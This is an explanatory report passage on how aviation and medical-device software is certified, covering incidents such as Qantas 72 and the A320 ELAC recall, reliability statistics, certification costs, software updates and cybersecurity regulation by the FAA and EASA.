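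Whether the claim is true depends on its wording, as two in-flight upsets near Western Australia show. A software fault can injure people or nearly destroy an aircraft without causing a crash. A program can also do exactly what its requirements say and still bring an aircraft down, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX.

On 1 August 2005, Malaysia Airlines flight 124, a Boeing 777, was climbing out of Perth on autopilot when its displays indicated that it was close to both its maximum speed and its stalling speed. It pitched up and climbed from about 38,000 to 41,000 feet, while its indicated speed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The pilot disconnected the autopilot, regained control and returned to Perth, and nobody was hurt.

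According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigation report *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007), the aircraft took its acceleration readings from a unit containing six sensors. One of them had failed in June 2001 and, unusually, gave high readings instead of zero. The unit's software stopped using that sensor, but after a restart it no longer treated it as faulty. When another sensor failed four years later, the software began using the first one again and passed its false readings to the flight controls. The manufacturer found four other units in which two sensors had failed without any such effect.

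The software complied with DO-178B. In *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, Johnson and Holloway trace the error to the original version, where certification testing missed it. The testers had worked from the requirements and had not considered this sequence of failures. Other parts of the program hid the error until version 4, when a change meant to make workshop repairs easier exposed it, and it was still there in version 7. Johnson and Holloway say the programmers' implementation of a requirement to check the sensors was flawed, so this was the kind of error DO-178B is supposed to catch. The ATSB classed the event as a serious incident, which contradicts Rushby's version of the claim if "serious incident" there has its official meaning.

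Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet on 7 October 2008 when one of its three air data units began sending brief false readings. The flight-control computers compared the angle of attack from all three units. If one of the two main readings differed sharply from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. They could not handle false readings 1.2 seconds apart and commanded the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

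ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) calls this a design limitation in the software. The programmers had apparently implemented the method as the designers intended, and peer reviews, a system safety assessment, simulations and tests had all failed to reveal the gap. Airbus developed the system in 1991 and 1992, and DO-178B came out in 1992, so the case is a poor test of DO-178B or DO-178C.

| Wording of the claim | Cases that contradict it |
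|---|---|
| No airliner has crashed because certified code departed from its requirements | None of these |
| No airliner has had a serious incident for that reason | Malaysia Airlines 124 |
| No airliner has crashed because of what certified software commanded | The two 737 MAX crashes |
| No airliner accident has injured people because of what certified software commanded | Qantas 72 and the two 737 MAX crashes |

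Only the narrowest wording survives all of these cases. It is still a considerable achievement, given how many flights depend on such code.

The Qantas accident also shows how little even a large fleet's record can prove. It was the only known case of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The ATSB judged that a worse outcome was very unlikely and classed the effect as hazardous, so the rate was within the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. But a design with a true rate of 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, above the limit, would have a 5 percent chance of causing no more than one such event in that time. Had the ATSB classed the effect as catastrophic, the observed rate would have been about 36 times the limit for that class, 10⁻⁹ per hour.

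### How long a test would have to run

In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* why manufacturers cannot in practice avoid these arguments by testing the most critical programs until their failure rates are known. A program always gives the same answer to the same input in the same internal state, but inputs arrive from the outside world more or less at random, so failures do too. If a program fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT).

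To be 95 percent confident that a program's failure rate is below λ per hour, a tester must run it for about 3/λ hours without a failure. A program that fails at rate λ has a 5 percent chance of passing a T-hour test when λT equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3.

| Failure rate to demonstrate, per hour | Test hours with no failure | Time on one machine | Time on 100 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
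| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

When the ATSB reported on Qantas 72, the whole A330 and A340 fleet had flown about a hundredth of the hours in the last row. If the program failed during the test, the manufacturer would have to correct it and start the test again.

Butler and Finelli considered several ways around the problem. One, which some engineers use, is to fit a curve to the falling failure rate as programmers remove errors, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six experimental programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after one correction to 0.08 percent after six. But to meet a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, the programmers would have had to keep finding rarer and rarer errors, and finding the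 last one would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Running tests faster than real time helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a system receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, it could meet the same target after 16 days of testing. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so testing them at that speed would save no time.

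Duplication doesn't solve the problem either. It works for hardware because, as *The Concept of an Autonomic Avionics Platform* (2021) explains, engineers can reach 10⁻⁹ by installing enough components that each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If two computers fail independently at that rate, the chance that both fail in the same hour is about 10⁻¹⁰. The software equivalent would be two programs written by separate teams, but separate teams can make the same mistake. Butler and Finelli concluded that independence could not be shown by experiment at such low failure rates.

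Computers have become much faster since 1993, and engineers can now simulate enormous numbers of test hours. But according to Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, engineers must then know that the simulator resembles the aircraft and that the program judging each result as right or wrong is reliable. The chance of an error in either could easily exceed one in a billion.

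### Why regulators rely on process

Since no test can demonstrate the required failure rate, authorities approve software largely on evidence of how a company developed and checked it. Littlewood and Strigini criticised this approach in an article written in 1990. They summarised the position behind DO-178B as saying that aviation needs a very low probability of failure, nobody can prove that a program achieves it, and so the authorities settle for another, insufficient method. Some readers called this summary a caricature. Others used the same mathematics to defend DO-178B, arguing that a regulator should not demand a proof that nobody can supply.

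No objective in DO-178C measures safety, or even correctness, directly, so the authority has to infer from records of reviews and tests that the program is probably right. Demanding an impossible test would achieve nothing, as defenders of this approach say, but that does not show that the approach works. Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence that following recommended practices improves the odds of success. They were astonished that users of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, still could not agree on how much reliability to infer when a system's makers had followed its recommended practices.

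They also suggested a better way to interpret process evidence. Reviews and proofs are meant to remove every error, so they bear on the probability that a program has no faults at all. Rushby built an explanation of certification on this idea. Let p be the probability that the software is free of faults, and let q be the chance that a faulty version fails on any one flight. The probability of n flights without a software failure is then

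p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

If p is 0.99 and q is one in a million, the chance of 10,000 flights without failure is 99.99 percent. Over 100 million flights the second term shrinks to almost nothing, but the chance is still 99 percent because fault-free software never fails. Good reason to believe that a program is fault-free therefore supports a claim about the life of a whole fleet, which no feasible test could do.

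The second term matters if the software has a fault, but failure-free service makes it less of a concern. Rushby calculated that when p is above 0.9, a record of failure-free flights supports reasonable confidence that the total will reach about ten times as many without a failure. A thousand test flights would support confidence in the first 10,000 flights, those would support confidence in the first 100,000, and six of these steps reach a billion. Airlines receive new aircraft gradually, so the fleet's exposure grows roughly as the evidence does. Rushby called this the first scientific explanation of how software certification in commercial aviation works.

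This argument fits what regulators do, but it needs a value for p, the probability that a program is fault-free, and nobody has measured one. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) proposes asking certifiers how many of 100 programs that met a given group of DO-178C objectives would ever fail because of faulty low-level requirements, and checking the answers against programs already in service. An aircraft also carries many programs. If it had 100, each with an independent 99 percent chance of being fault-free, the chance that all of them were would be 37 percent. A long record for one version of a program is also weaker evidence about the next, because a change can expose an old fault. The fault on Malaysia Airlines 124 had no effect until a software change removed the checks that hid it and particular sensors failed in a particular way.

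*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) uses a hypothetical example to show how much small doubts about a safety analysis matter. Suppose 90 percent of newly certified airliner models have at most one accident in 10 million flights, but the analysis is wrong for the other 10 percent, which crash once in 100 flights. A passenger who knows nothing more about a new model faces a risk of about one in 1,000 per flight, almost all of it from the chance that the analysis is wrong. The certified figure therefore describes the risk only if the analysis behind it is right.

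Accident-free flights would soon rule out a model as bad as the one in the example. After 1,000 of them, the passenger's risk would be about 1.5 in 10 million. Subtler errors take much longer to exclude. If the bad models crashed once in 100,000 flights, the initial risk would be about one in a million, and 1,000 safe flights would hardly change it. Regulators who watch the first years of service closely therefore gather evidence they could not have had before approval.

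### What researchers have measured

In 2014 the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway organised a workshop on how to find out whether software safety standards work. Their paper, *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, reported little compelling evidence that the standards work and little agreement on what "work" means. A standard might work by limiting doubt about how a program will behave, preventing known mistakes, making developers more competent or giving certifiers the power to refuse bad designs. Each of these needs a different test, and a standard could succeed at one and fail at another.

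*Software for Dependable Systems*, the report of a 2007 US National Academies inquiry, found that definitive evidence was rarely available for the techniques that standards require or recommend. These include MC/DC, the coverage measure for Level A software. Experts disagreed about its value, and there was little public data to settle the question.

In principle, researchers can test a single technique by planting errors in a program, asking some engineers to use the technique and others not to, and counting the errors each group finds. Because the researchers control the conditions, they can tell what caused a difference. But professional engineers rarely have time to take part, students may not behave like them, and a short exercise does not resemble a flight-control project that lasts years. Adding up the results for separate techniques would also not give the value of a whole standard,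 because one check may catch what another misses.

Studies of past projects avoid these problems but have others. Companies keep their fault records private, partly for fear of lawsuits and competitors, and they count faults differently. One may record every error, while another records only those found after the first round of testing. Crash records don't help to compare standards if neither group of aircraft being compared has had a crash caused by faulty code.

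Regulators' corrective orders could supply more data. An airworthiness directive requires operators to act when evidence suggests that an aircraft is no longer safe enough, according to EASA's *What are Airworthiness Directives?* The threshold is well short of a crash. It includes events that would cause serious injury or overload the crew so much that they could not be relied on, unless the probability is within the permitted limit, according to the British guidance in CAA's *AMC 21.A.3B(b) Unsafe condition*. After Malaysia Airlines 124, the FAA issued a directive that made 777 operators reinstall older software, FlightGlobal reported. A count of directives that correct software, sorted by software level and flight hours, would show how often certified programs turned out to be unsafe. Strigini and his colleagues plan to analyze airworthiness directives.

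### Why recalls are hard to read

In medicine, researchers have more events to count because manufacturers recall devices every week. According to Leverett and colleagues, an analysis of the 23 most serious recalls that the FDA recorded in the first half of 2010 found that software defects had probably caused at least six, or about a quarter. The analysis shows that dangerous software errors reached patients despite the FDA's procedures. It doesn't show how common those errors were, because it did not compare the six recalls with the number of software-controlled devices in use.

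A recall happens only if a device has a fault, somebody notices it, somebody traces it to the device, and the manufacturer or the FDA decides to act. Suppose one company monitors its pump closely and finds eight of its ten dangerous faults, while a competitor finds only two of the twenty in its own pump. If every fault found leads to a recall, the first company will have four times as many recalls despite having half as many faults. Better monitoring would make a whole industry look worse in the same way. Software may also be recalled more often than hardware because it is cheaper to correct.

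Unlike plane crashes, which are public, device failures in hospitals are unlikely to be noticed because they harm patients one at a time, and many of those patients are already very ill. Leverett and colleagues add that design errors in controls may not be counted at all. Some versions of one infusion pump used the 2 and 0 keys to raise and lower the dose, while others with the same model number used 5 and 0. As of 2017, the FDA appeared never to have recalled a pump for being confusing to use, despite many complaints.

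The number of recalls also depends on regulators' priorities. The FDA acted against the Hospira Symbiq pump over its security flaw, while pumps that had killed patients in accidents stayed on sale. Researchers had found similar flaws in at least 300 other devices, but the FDA was unwilling to investigate them, so a count of recalls would include only one insecure pump.

Under the European directives in force in 2017, neither the notified bodies nor national authorities could require a manufacturer to study a device after approval, so Europe did not collect the data needed for a comparison with the United States.

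### Rules, careful firms and everything around them

Aviation's safety record has at least three plausible causes. The certification rules may prevent errors. They may instead keep out companies that would make more errors, since a firm that cannot manage its own documents will not get through certification. Several participants at the 2014 workshop thought the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software if the standards disappeared. The rest of the aviation system may also stop software errors from causing crashes.

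Good evidence supports the last of these. On Malaysia Airlines 124, the flight-control computer compared the false readings with those of a separate backup unit and used a middle value, which reduced the first pitching movement. According to Johnson and Holloway, engineers had considered this protection unnecessary after earlier analysis and testing. The pilot then flew the aircraft by hand. On Qantas 72, the crew responded correctly, and passengers wearing seat belts suffered far fewer and less severe injuries. Investigators explained both events, and the manufacturers changed the software. MCAS, by contrast, did not compare readings from different sensors.

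Hospital staff have much less protection from unfamiliar controls than pilots do. An airline must retrain pilots who move to an aircraft with a different cockpit, which gives manufacturers a reason to keep controls alike. Boeing gave the 757 and 767 the same layout so that pilots could qualify on both at once. A nurse may use infusion pumps from six manufacturers, each with different controls, and nobody requires the hospital to pay for retraining. Medical regulators ask for many of the same software records as aviation authorities, so this contrast supports the view that safety also depends on the surroundings in which software is used. The comparison is imperfect because medical devices are also far more varied and their software rules are looser.

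Pilots and backup systems cannot fully explain aviation's safety record. They stop an occasional error from killing people, but they could not cope with computers that misbehaved on every tenth flight. The A330 and A340 flew 28 million hours with one upset from the flaw that caused the Qantas accident, so uneventful flights must be due mostly to the systems themselves, including their software. This record does not show whether the rules or the companies' own practices made the software good.

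The best way to find out would be to compare programs from the same company. John McDermid, a professor at York, proposed at the workshop that researchers test whether standards work better at their higher levels. If one manufacturer's Level A programs had far fewer dangerous errors than its Level C programs of similar size and complexity, differences between companies could not be the reason. Staffing still might be, because a manufacturer will probably give its most critical code to its best engineers. Manufacturers already have the data, since they must record the faults found in every certified program.

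## What does certification cost, and how is certified software updated?

Certification adds a large but poorly measured amount to the cost of software, and the maker pays part of that amount again after every change. Most published figures come from companies that sell ways to reduce the cost.

### Where the cost figures come from

Recent papers repeat the claims that Level A aircraft software costs about $100 a line and that engineers produce 3 to 12 lines a day each, averaged over all the work, including reviews and tests. *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026), a survey of the program-checking tool of that name, cites a 2018 blog post for both figures. The blogger had copied the range of 3 to 12 lines from a chart of "industry experience" with the older DO-178B, in a cost study for Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic. The study also contained less pessimistic cost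 models. Its file is no longer on Eurocontrol's website, so readers cannot easily check how many projects the chart covered.

The figure of $100 a line also comes from sellers. Aviation Today's *DO-178C* attributes the figure, which it says applies "in some cases", to Real-Time Innovations, which sells a communications component with its Level A evidence already prepared. A Synopsys brochure for its code-checking tool Coverity put the cost at $25 to $100 a line and said that scrutiny of the most critical code could double that.

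The next table compares the Eurocontrol chart with figures that the consultancy AFuzion drew from more than 20 drone projects. One person-year is 220 working days.

| Software level | Lines per engineer per day (Eurocontrol chart) | Person-years for 100,000 lines | Cost relative to Level E (AFuzion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3–12 | 38–152 | 1.79 |
| B | 8–20 | 23–57 | 1.71 |
| C | 15–40 | 11–30 | 1.55 |
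| D | 25–64 | 7–18 | 1.15 |

A line of Level A code takes five to eight times as much work as a line of Level D code on the Eurocontrol chart, but costs only about 1.6 times as much by AFuzion's figures. Part of the difference may come from what each source assumes a team would do without certification. The blogger thought good teams write at most 16 lines a day of important software that nobody's life depends on, which is already within the chart's range for Level B. A company that already works this carefully would pay much less extra for certification than one that doesn't.

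Aviation Week's *While It Might Take Only One Man-Year* estimates that a Level A program takes one person-year to write and 6 to 10 to certify. It is at least plausible that certification takes more work than writing, because more than half of DO-178C's objectives concern verification (Ribeiro, Silva and Aguiar, *Beyond Tradition*, 2023).

In the 2025 fiscal year, the FDA's standard fee for a medical device was $24,335 for a 510(k) submission and $540,783 for premarket approval. These fees do not cover the manufacturer's tests, clinical trials and documents, which usually cost far more.

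### A flight controller and an operating system

At $100 a line, a flight controller with 100,000 lines of code would cost $10 million. Synopsys's range, including its doubling, gives $2.5 million to $20 million. The Eurocontrol chart gives $8 million to $33 million if an engineer costs the company $1,000 a day. The cost is probably in the millions or low tens of millions, but the sources don't support a more exact figure.

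The same calculation for an operating system of 50 million lines, a size people often quote for Windows, gives $5 billion and between 19,000 and 76,000 person-years. This is only an illustration, because the price per line comes from programs that do a fixed job on a known computer. An operating system runs on countless combinations of machines and other programs, and the combinations to test grow faster than the code. The calculation also puts every line at Level A, whereas a designer would more likely isolate a small core that protects everything else and certify only that core to the highest level. Assigning levels also requires first deciding which failures matter, and no safety assessment exists for an operating system in general use.

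The total cost alone would not rule out certifying Windows, since Microsoft spent about $32 billion on research and development in its 2025 financial year. Updates would be a harder problem, because Microsoft changes Windows every month and each change would affect some of the certification evidence.

### How an aircraft program changes

A manufacturer that changes an approved program must first carry out a change-impact analysis. Under EASA's guidance, the analysis must establish how far the change extends, how it affects the rest of the software and which checks to repeat. The team then repeats those checks and summarises the results for the authority.

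Suppose the maker of the spoiler software described earlier lowers the wheel-speed limit from 60 knots to 50. The team follows the traceability links from the system requirement to HLR-7, then to the source code and the test cases. Testers add cases just above and below 50 knots and repeat the others. But if the automatic brakes read the same "fast" signal, they will now act at 50 knots too, so the team must also repeat the brake tests. If the team missed this connection, it would certify the spoilers again without examining the change in the brakes.

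A software maker can reuse the approval of an unchanged program on another aircraft, as with reusable components, if the software level is high enough and the maker has dealt with any safety problems in service. A company can also modify old software under the edition of DO-178 that applied when the software was first approved, if the company still has the plans, processes and tools, but it may not then claim that the result satisfies DO-178C.

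Impact analysis depends on engineers knowing how the parts of a program affect one another. On Malaysia Airlines Flight 124, an update meant to make workshop repairs easier had exposed an old error that other code had masked.

Once the authority has approved a change, the manufacturer usually offers it to airlines in a service bulletin, which explains how to install it. Airlines can generally decide whether and when to install it. If the old version is unsafe, the authority issues an airworthiness directive, and nobody may fly the aircraft except as the directive allows. Under EASA's guidance, aircraft should have protection against corrupted or partly loaded software and against anyone switching on the loading function by accident during flight.

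### The A320 emergency of November 2025

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320, cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark, pitched down without a command. The autopilot corrected this in four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from BEA, the French accident investigator. BEA thought the aircraft was probably switching at the time between its two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move the control surfaces for pitch and roll. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, according to FlightGlobal's *JetBlue A320 lost 100ft altitude in upset that preceded software grounding*, but 22 people suffered minor injuries.

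The aircraft was running version L104 of the ELAC software, which Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) had listed as new in February 2024. L104 was meant to improve safety by reducing the risk of pilots losing control, according to AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall?* On 28 November, Airbus told airlines in *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025) that computers with L104 were vulnerable to solar flares. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overstress the aircraft's structure. Earlier versions did not have the problem.

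A particle from space can flip a bit in a computer's memory or processor. Engineers expect this and normally protect an aircraft by having several computers check one another. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, recalls that when he worked on the landing gear of the Airbus A380, his team kept three copies of every critical value so that the program could replace a damaged one. Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, suspects that L104 added a function that the other computers did not check and that had too little protection of this kind, though he calls this a guess. As of May 2026 American investigators had not finished their inquiry, and in July EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) still described the computer's malfunction as a "possible contributing factor". In its announcement of the directive, EASA was firmer and attributed the malfunction to a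 susceptibility introduced by a software update.

Airbus, EASA and the FAA all acted on 28 November, 29 days after the incident. Airlines had to go back to the previous version, L103+, before each aircraft's next flight, though an aircraft could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. On some aircraft, mechanics loaded the old software into each computer in turn and checked the part number. On others, they had to replace both computers. Airbus allowed three hours of labour per aircraft.

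About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. The French transport minister said airlines had repaired more than 5,000 by 29 November and that about 900 would need new computers, according to Travel Tomorrow. By 1 December fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting, according to Airbus (2025). Avianca stopped selling tickets for dates up to 8 December, according to ARY News' *6,000 A320 jets now modified, says Airbus*. In the United States, FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 of 2,007 registered aircraft needed the change, at $255 each in labour, excluding parts and cancelled flights.

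The repair was quick because L103+ had already been in service, so nobody had to write and test new code in a hurry. Even so, EASA's directive of July 2026 required airlines to amend the flight manuals of the affected aircraft. The case also counts against certification, because an approved update made a safe computer less safe in a way that published guidance had warned about for years. Daniels was surprised that this happened so soon after release.

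### When a medical device needs a new review

The manufacturer of a medical device first decides whether a change needs the FDA's permission. Under FDA guidance from 2017, a company with a cleared device should make a new 510(k) submission if a software change could significantly affect how the device performs clinically, or if it adds or alters a protection against serious harm. A change that restores the device to its cleared specification, or only strengthens its security, normally needs no submission. The company must record its reasoning, and inspectors can read that record.

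The insulin pump described earlier could miscalculate a dose after a patient changed time zones. A check that uses elapsed time rather than the clock would control a potentially fatal hazard, so the manufacturer would probably need a new clearance to add it. The FDA aims to decide a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting the time it spends waiting for the manufacturer's answers. Under the guidance, a safety improvement may therefore take longer to release than a minor change to the pump's menus.

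From 2017 to 2022 the FDA tried to shorten this process by vetting companies instead of products. Nine firms, including Apple, Fitbit, Samsung and Roche, joined its Software Precertification pilot. The FDA planned to assess each company on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and working culture. A company that did well would get a faster review, or no review for its less risky products, and would monitor its software in use.

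However, the law required the FDA to judge each device, so the agency could test the idea only alongside ordinary reviews. The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and concluded that such an approach would need new legislation. The pilot therefore did not show whether vetting firms is safe. The Boeing 737 MAX is a reason for doubt, because Boeing was an experienced company with a large approved unit of its own, and the fault arose in a change that its staff considered routine.

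In December 2022, Congress allowed manufacturers to include in a submission a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes they intend to make. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. Under the FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, the plan also sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test the changes, and assesses their benefits and risks.

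Suppose a company wants to retrain its eye-disease detection program every three months. Its plan might forbid the release of any version that finds fewer than 85 percent of cases in a fixed set of photographs. Adding a second disease would be outside the plan. With 300 diseased patients in the test set, a measured rate of 87 percent has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the true rate could be below 85 percent. If the company compared each version only with the one before, the program could get slightly worse every quarter and never fail the test. Comparing every version with the one the FDA reviewed would prevent this.

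### Monthly and daily updates

| Change | Who decides on release | Typical timing |
|---|---|---|
| A320 return to L103+ | Airbus, then EASA and the FAA by directive | 29 days to the order, about 3 more for nearly all aircraft |
| Device change that needs a 510(k) | FDA | Target of 90 days of FDA time |
| Device change within an authorised plan | Manufacturer | As the plan allows |
| Windows security update | Microsoft | Monthly, sooner if urgent |
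| CrowdStrike's threat information | CrowdStrike | Several times a day |

Daily updates are the kind that crashed Windows computers in July 2024. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. L104 spread gradually as airlines installed it, and A320s flew with it for months before one incident exposed the weakness. An airline can also ground its aircraft until mechanics have repaired them, but a hospital can't easily do without all its computers for three days.

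Slow updates give attackers more time to exploit weaknesses, and a security certificate that covers one exact version may no longer apply after a patch. Any regulator of business software would therefore need to approve a company's process for making changes, because it could not examine each change first.

### What is making certification cheaper

The most striking published result is for agile methods. In Umer's comparison of two Level A projects, the one with short cycles took 76 percent less effort per requirement and had less than half the defect density. But repeating the checks in every cycle increased verification work, and differences between the teams or the products could account for much of the gain.

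Automation also looks promising, although the savings are less certain. Dmitriev, Zafar and colleagues (2020), in *A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process*, estimated that their process took about half the effort of average Level C software. Their software was experimental and met only some of the objectives, so the saving for a certified product is still a forecast. Macedo, Fernandes and Ribeiro (2025), in *CertiA360*, describe a tool that shows which requirements, code and tests a proposed change affects. They expect it to save labour, but it was an unfinished prototype not yet tested in industrial case studies.

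Reusing a component spreads the cost of its certification evidence across projects. If a 30,000-line operating system costs $3 million to certify and ten aircraft projects use it, each project's share is $300,000, plus the cost of the tests it must repeat on its own computer. This saving is calculated, not measured, and it lasts only while all the buyers can accept the same unchanged version.

For parts of the A380's flight software, Airbus engineers replaced tests of individual routines with mathematical proofs that each routine meets its specification for every permitted input. A computer can repeat such a proof after a change with little extra labour, although engineers must still test the whole program on the aircraft's computer. Bernardi and colleagues report that CompCert, a compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness, cut the worst-case running time of some Airbus software by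 12 percent, but this figure does not measure any saving in the cost of certification.

AI models can now draft code, tests and proofs, but the savings depend on which part of the work they take over. By Aviation Week's figures, a company that could produce its Level A code with no labor would save one person-year out of 7 to 11, or 9 to 14 percent. Automating the certification evidence could save more. Dantas and colleagues describe a trial with Lockheed Martin's systems in which a language model turned written requirements into precise statements and a model checker tested the code against them. They report no savings, though they had good reason to mention any, since one of them, Cordeiro, leads the tool's development and co-founded a company based on it.

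The FAA and EASA circulars on DO-178C date from 2017 and have no separate rules for AI-written material. A manufacturer can therefore use AI to draft anything, but it must still meet the same objectives. If it relies on the AI's output without checking it, it has to qualify the AI as a tool. That would be very hard for a large language model, because its supplier may replace it every few months and it can give different answers to the same request. The FDA also holds the manufacturer responsible for the records it submits, regardless of who or what drafted them.

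Proofs fit these rules better than tests do. A small, qualified checking program can confirm a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. An engineer must still confirm that the proved statement matches the requirement, because an AI that misreads HLR-7 could write a valid proof of the wrong statement. Tests written by the same model that wrote the code are weaker evidence, because one misunderstanding could cause both an error in the code and a test that fails to catch it.

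## Can safety regulators deal with attackers as well as accidents?

Safety regulators can require manufacturers to prepare for attackers, and the FAA and the FDA can both refuse a product on security grounds. But nobody can calculate the chance of an attack the way engineers calculate the chance that a valve will stick, and the regulators' powers are mostly limited to attacks that could injure somebody.

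### Why attackers upset safety reasoning

The Therac-25's editing error appeared only when an operator corrected an entry within about eight seconds, so most operators never encountered it. An attacker who knew about the error and had access to the keyboard would trigger it every time. How often ordinary users encounter a flaw is therefore a poor guide to the danger from someone looking for it.

Attackers undermine the arithmetic behind software testing. Failure-free test hours are evidence of a low failure rate only if the test inputs resemble those the program will meet in service. Attackers choose the inputs, and they prefer ones that no tester thought of. Rushby's argument that safe flights justify confidence in further flights has a similar gap, because it assumes that a faulty program is equally likely to fail on every flight. With attackers, the chance of failure could be zero for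 ten years and close to one in the week after somebody publishes a method of attack.

Backup systems also lose much of their value against attackers, because they rely on computers failing independently. An attacker who has broken into one computer can probably break into its backup the same way if both run the same program.

The insulin pump described earlier had a second processor that blocked any dose above the doctor's limit. This protects the patient from a large miscalculation, but if the limit is 10 units, an attacker who can send commands to the pump could order 10 units and then another 10. To prevent that, the engineers would have to ask who may send commands and who may change the limit, questions that don't arise when the hazard is a flat battery.

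A product can also become less secure without changing, because attackers get faster computers. Leverett and colleagues blame export controls on encryption for limiting the length of the secret keys in many cars' remote locks, so that thieves could find a key by trying them all. A 40-bit key, for example, has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A computer that tries a million a second needs almost 13 days to get through them, and one that tries a billion a second needs about 18 minutes.

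Engineers can use the same severity ratings for attacks as for accidents, because spoilers that rise in flight are catastrophic whether a fault or an attacker raises them. But instead of using a failure rate, they have to judge how much access, skill and equipment an attack would take, and that judgement can go out of date.

### Special conditions for aircraft

The FAA first faced the problem of attackers with the Boeing 787. The FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024) lists ways into a modern airliner's electronics, including maintenance laptops, USB devices, wireless sensors, satellite links and the process of loading new software. The agency found its ordinary regulations inadequate for these threats and has since dealt with them through special conditions, which are rules for a particular design with a novel feature that the general regulations don't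 cover.

The security conditions have generally required three things. The design must isolate or protect the aircraft's systems from unauthorised access, whether from inside or outside the aircraft. It must also prevent malicious and accidental changes to anything the aircraft needs for safe operation. Finally, the applicant must write procedures to keep these protections working once the aircraft is in service.

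According to *Aviation Cybersecurity*, a July 2026 report from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the applicant proposes how it will show compliance and sends the FAA a risk assessment. FAA engineers review the aircraft's architecture, and the applicant must reduce each risk to the FAA's satisfaction. The applicant then tests the protections on a prototype, following FAA-approved test plans. If the protections depend on action by the airline, the airline must run a network security programme for the aircraft that covers network access, software changes and incident response.

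Most applicants follow a family of industry standards that does for security roughly what SAE's guidelines and DO-178C do for safety. DO-326A, published in 2014 and identical to Europe's ED-202A, sets out the process. Engineers identify "threat conditions" (ways an attack could affect the aircraft), rate how severe each would be, choose protections and show that they work. DO-356A describes methods for this, and DO-355A covers what manufacturers and airlines must do after delivery. The FAA accepts these standards but, as with DO-178C, does not require them.

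The FAA issued 68 sets of security conditions from 2013 to 2022, each of which took its staff about 170 hours and cost about $13,500. In August 2024 it proposed to replace most of them with a general rule for large airliners, their engines and their propellers. The rule would directly save the agency only about $92,000 a year, and the FAA had no data on what manufacturers would save. The better reason for the rule is consistency, because conditions written one project at a time can come to differ from each other and from those of other countries.

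Regulators have been slow to adopt that rule. An advisory group of industry and government experts, including some from EASA, recommended it unanimously in 2016. EASA adopted its own version in July 2020. In the United States, the FAA was still writing conditions for individual designs in June 2026, when it published a set for Honeywell's modification of the Boeing 757, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026) noted. In July, GAO described the rule as a proposal, and FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* (2026), updated on 15 September, did not list it among the final rules.

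The delay has a limited effect on new designs, because the proposal mostly repeats what special conditions already require. The proposal does not help with aircraft that the FAA approved before it began to ask about attackers. For those aircraft, the agency can issue an airworthiness directive, as it would for a mechanical defect. In February 2026 it ordered locks on network ports of certain Bombardier aircraft, following an earlier Canadian directive (National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026)).

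Both the conditions and the proposed rule cover only attacks that could make the aircraft unsafe. The advisory group gave the example of the devices cabin crew use to take card payments. Stealing card numbers from them is a matter for other laws, unless the device also offers a way into a system that affects safety. The proposal also excludes physical attacks and radio jamming.

### What the auditors found

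GAO found that the FAA's procedures for new aircraft matched all the recognised security practices it checked them against. It was less satisfied with how the FAA protects its own networks, including those that support air traffic control. The FAA had fully carried out three of the seven objectives in its strategy for defending these networks. It had partly carried out the other four, which included monitoring its systems for attacks and controlling the accounts of users with special privileges. Seven parts of the FAA were supposed to track their progress, and only one could show that it had done so. The FAA revised the strategy in March 2026, and the Department of Transportation accepted GAO's recommendations.

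So the FAA requires more of manufacturers than it has achieved in its own systems. That is embarrassing, but the two jobs also differ. An aircraft maker starts with a new design and can keep the flight controls separate from everything else. The FAA runs old systems that it can't switch off while it replaces them, as do most companies that use business software.

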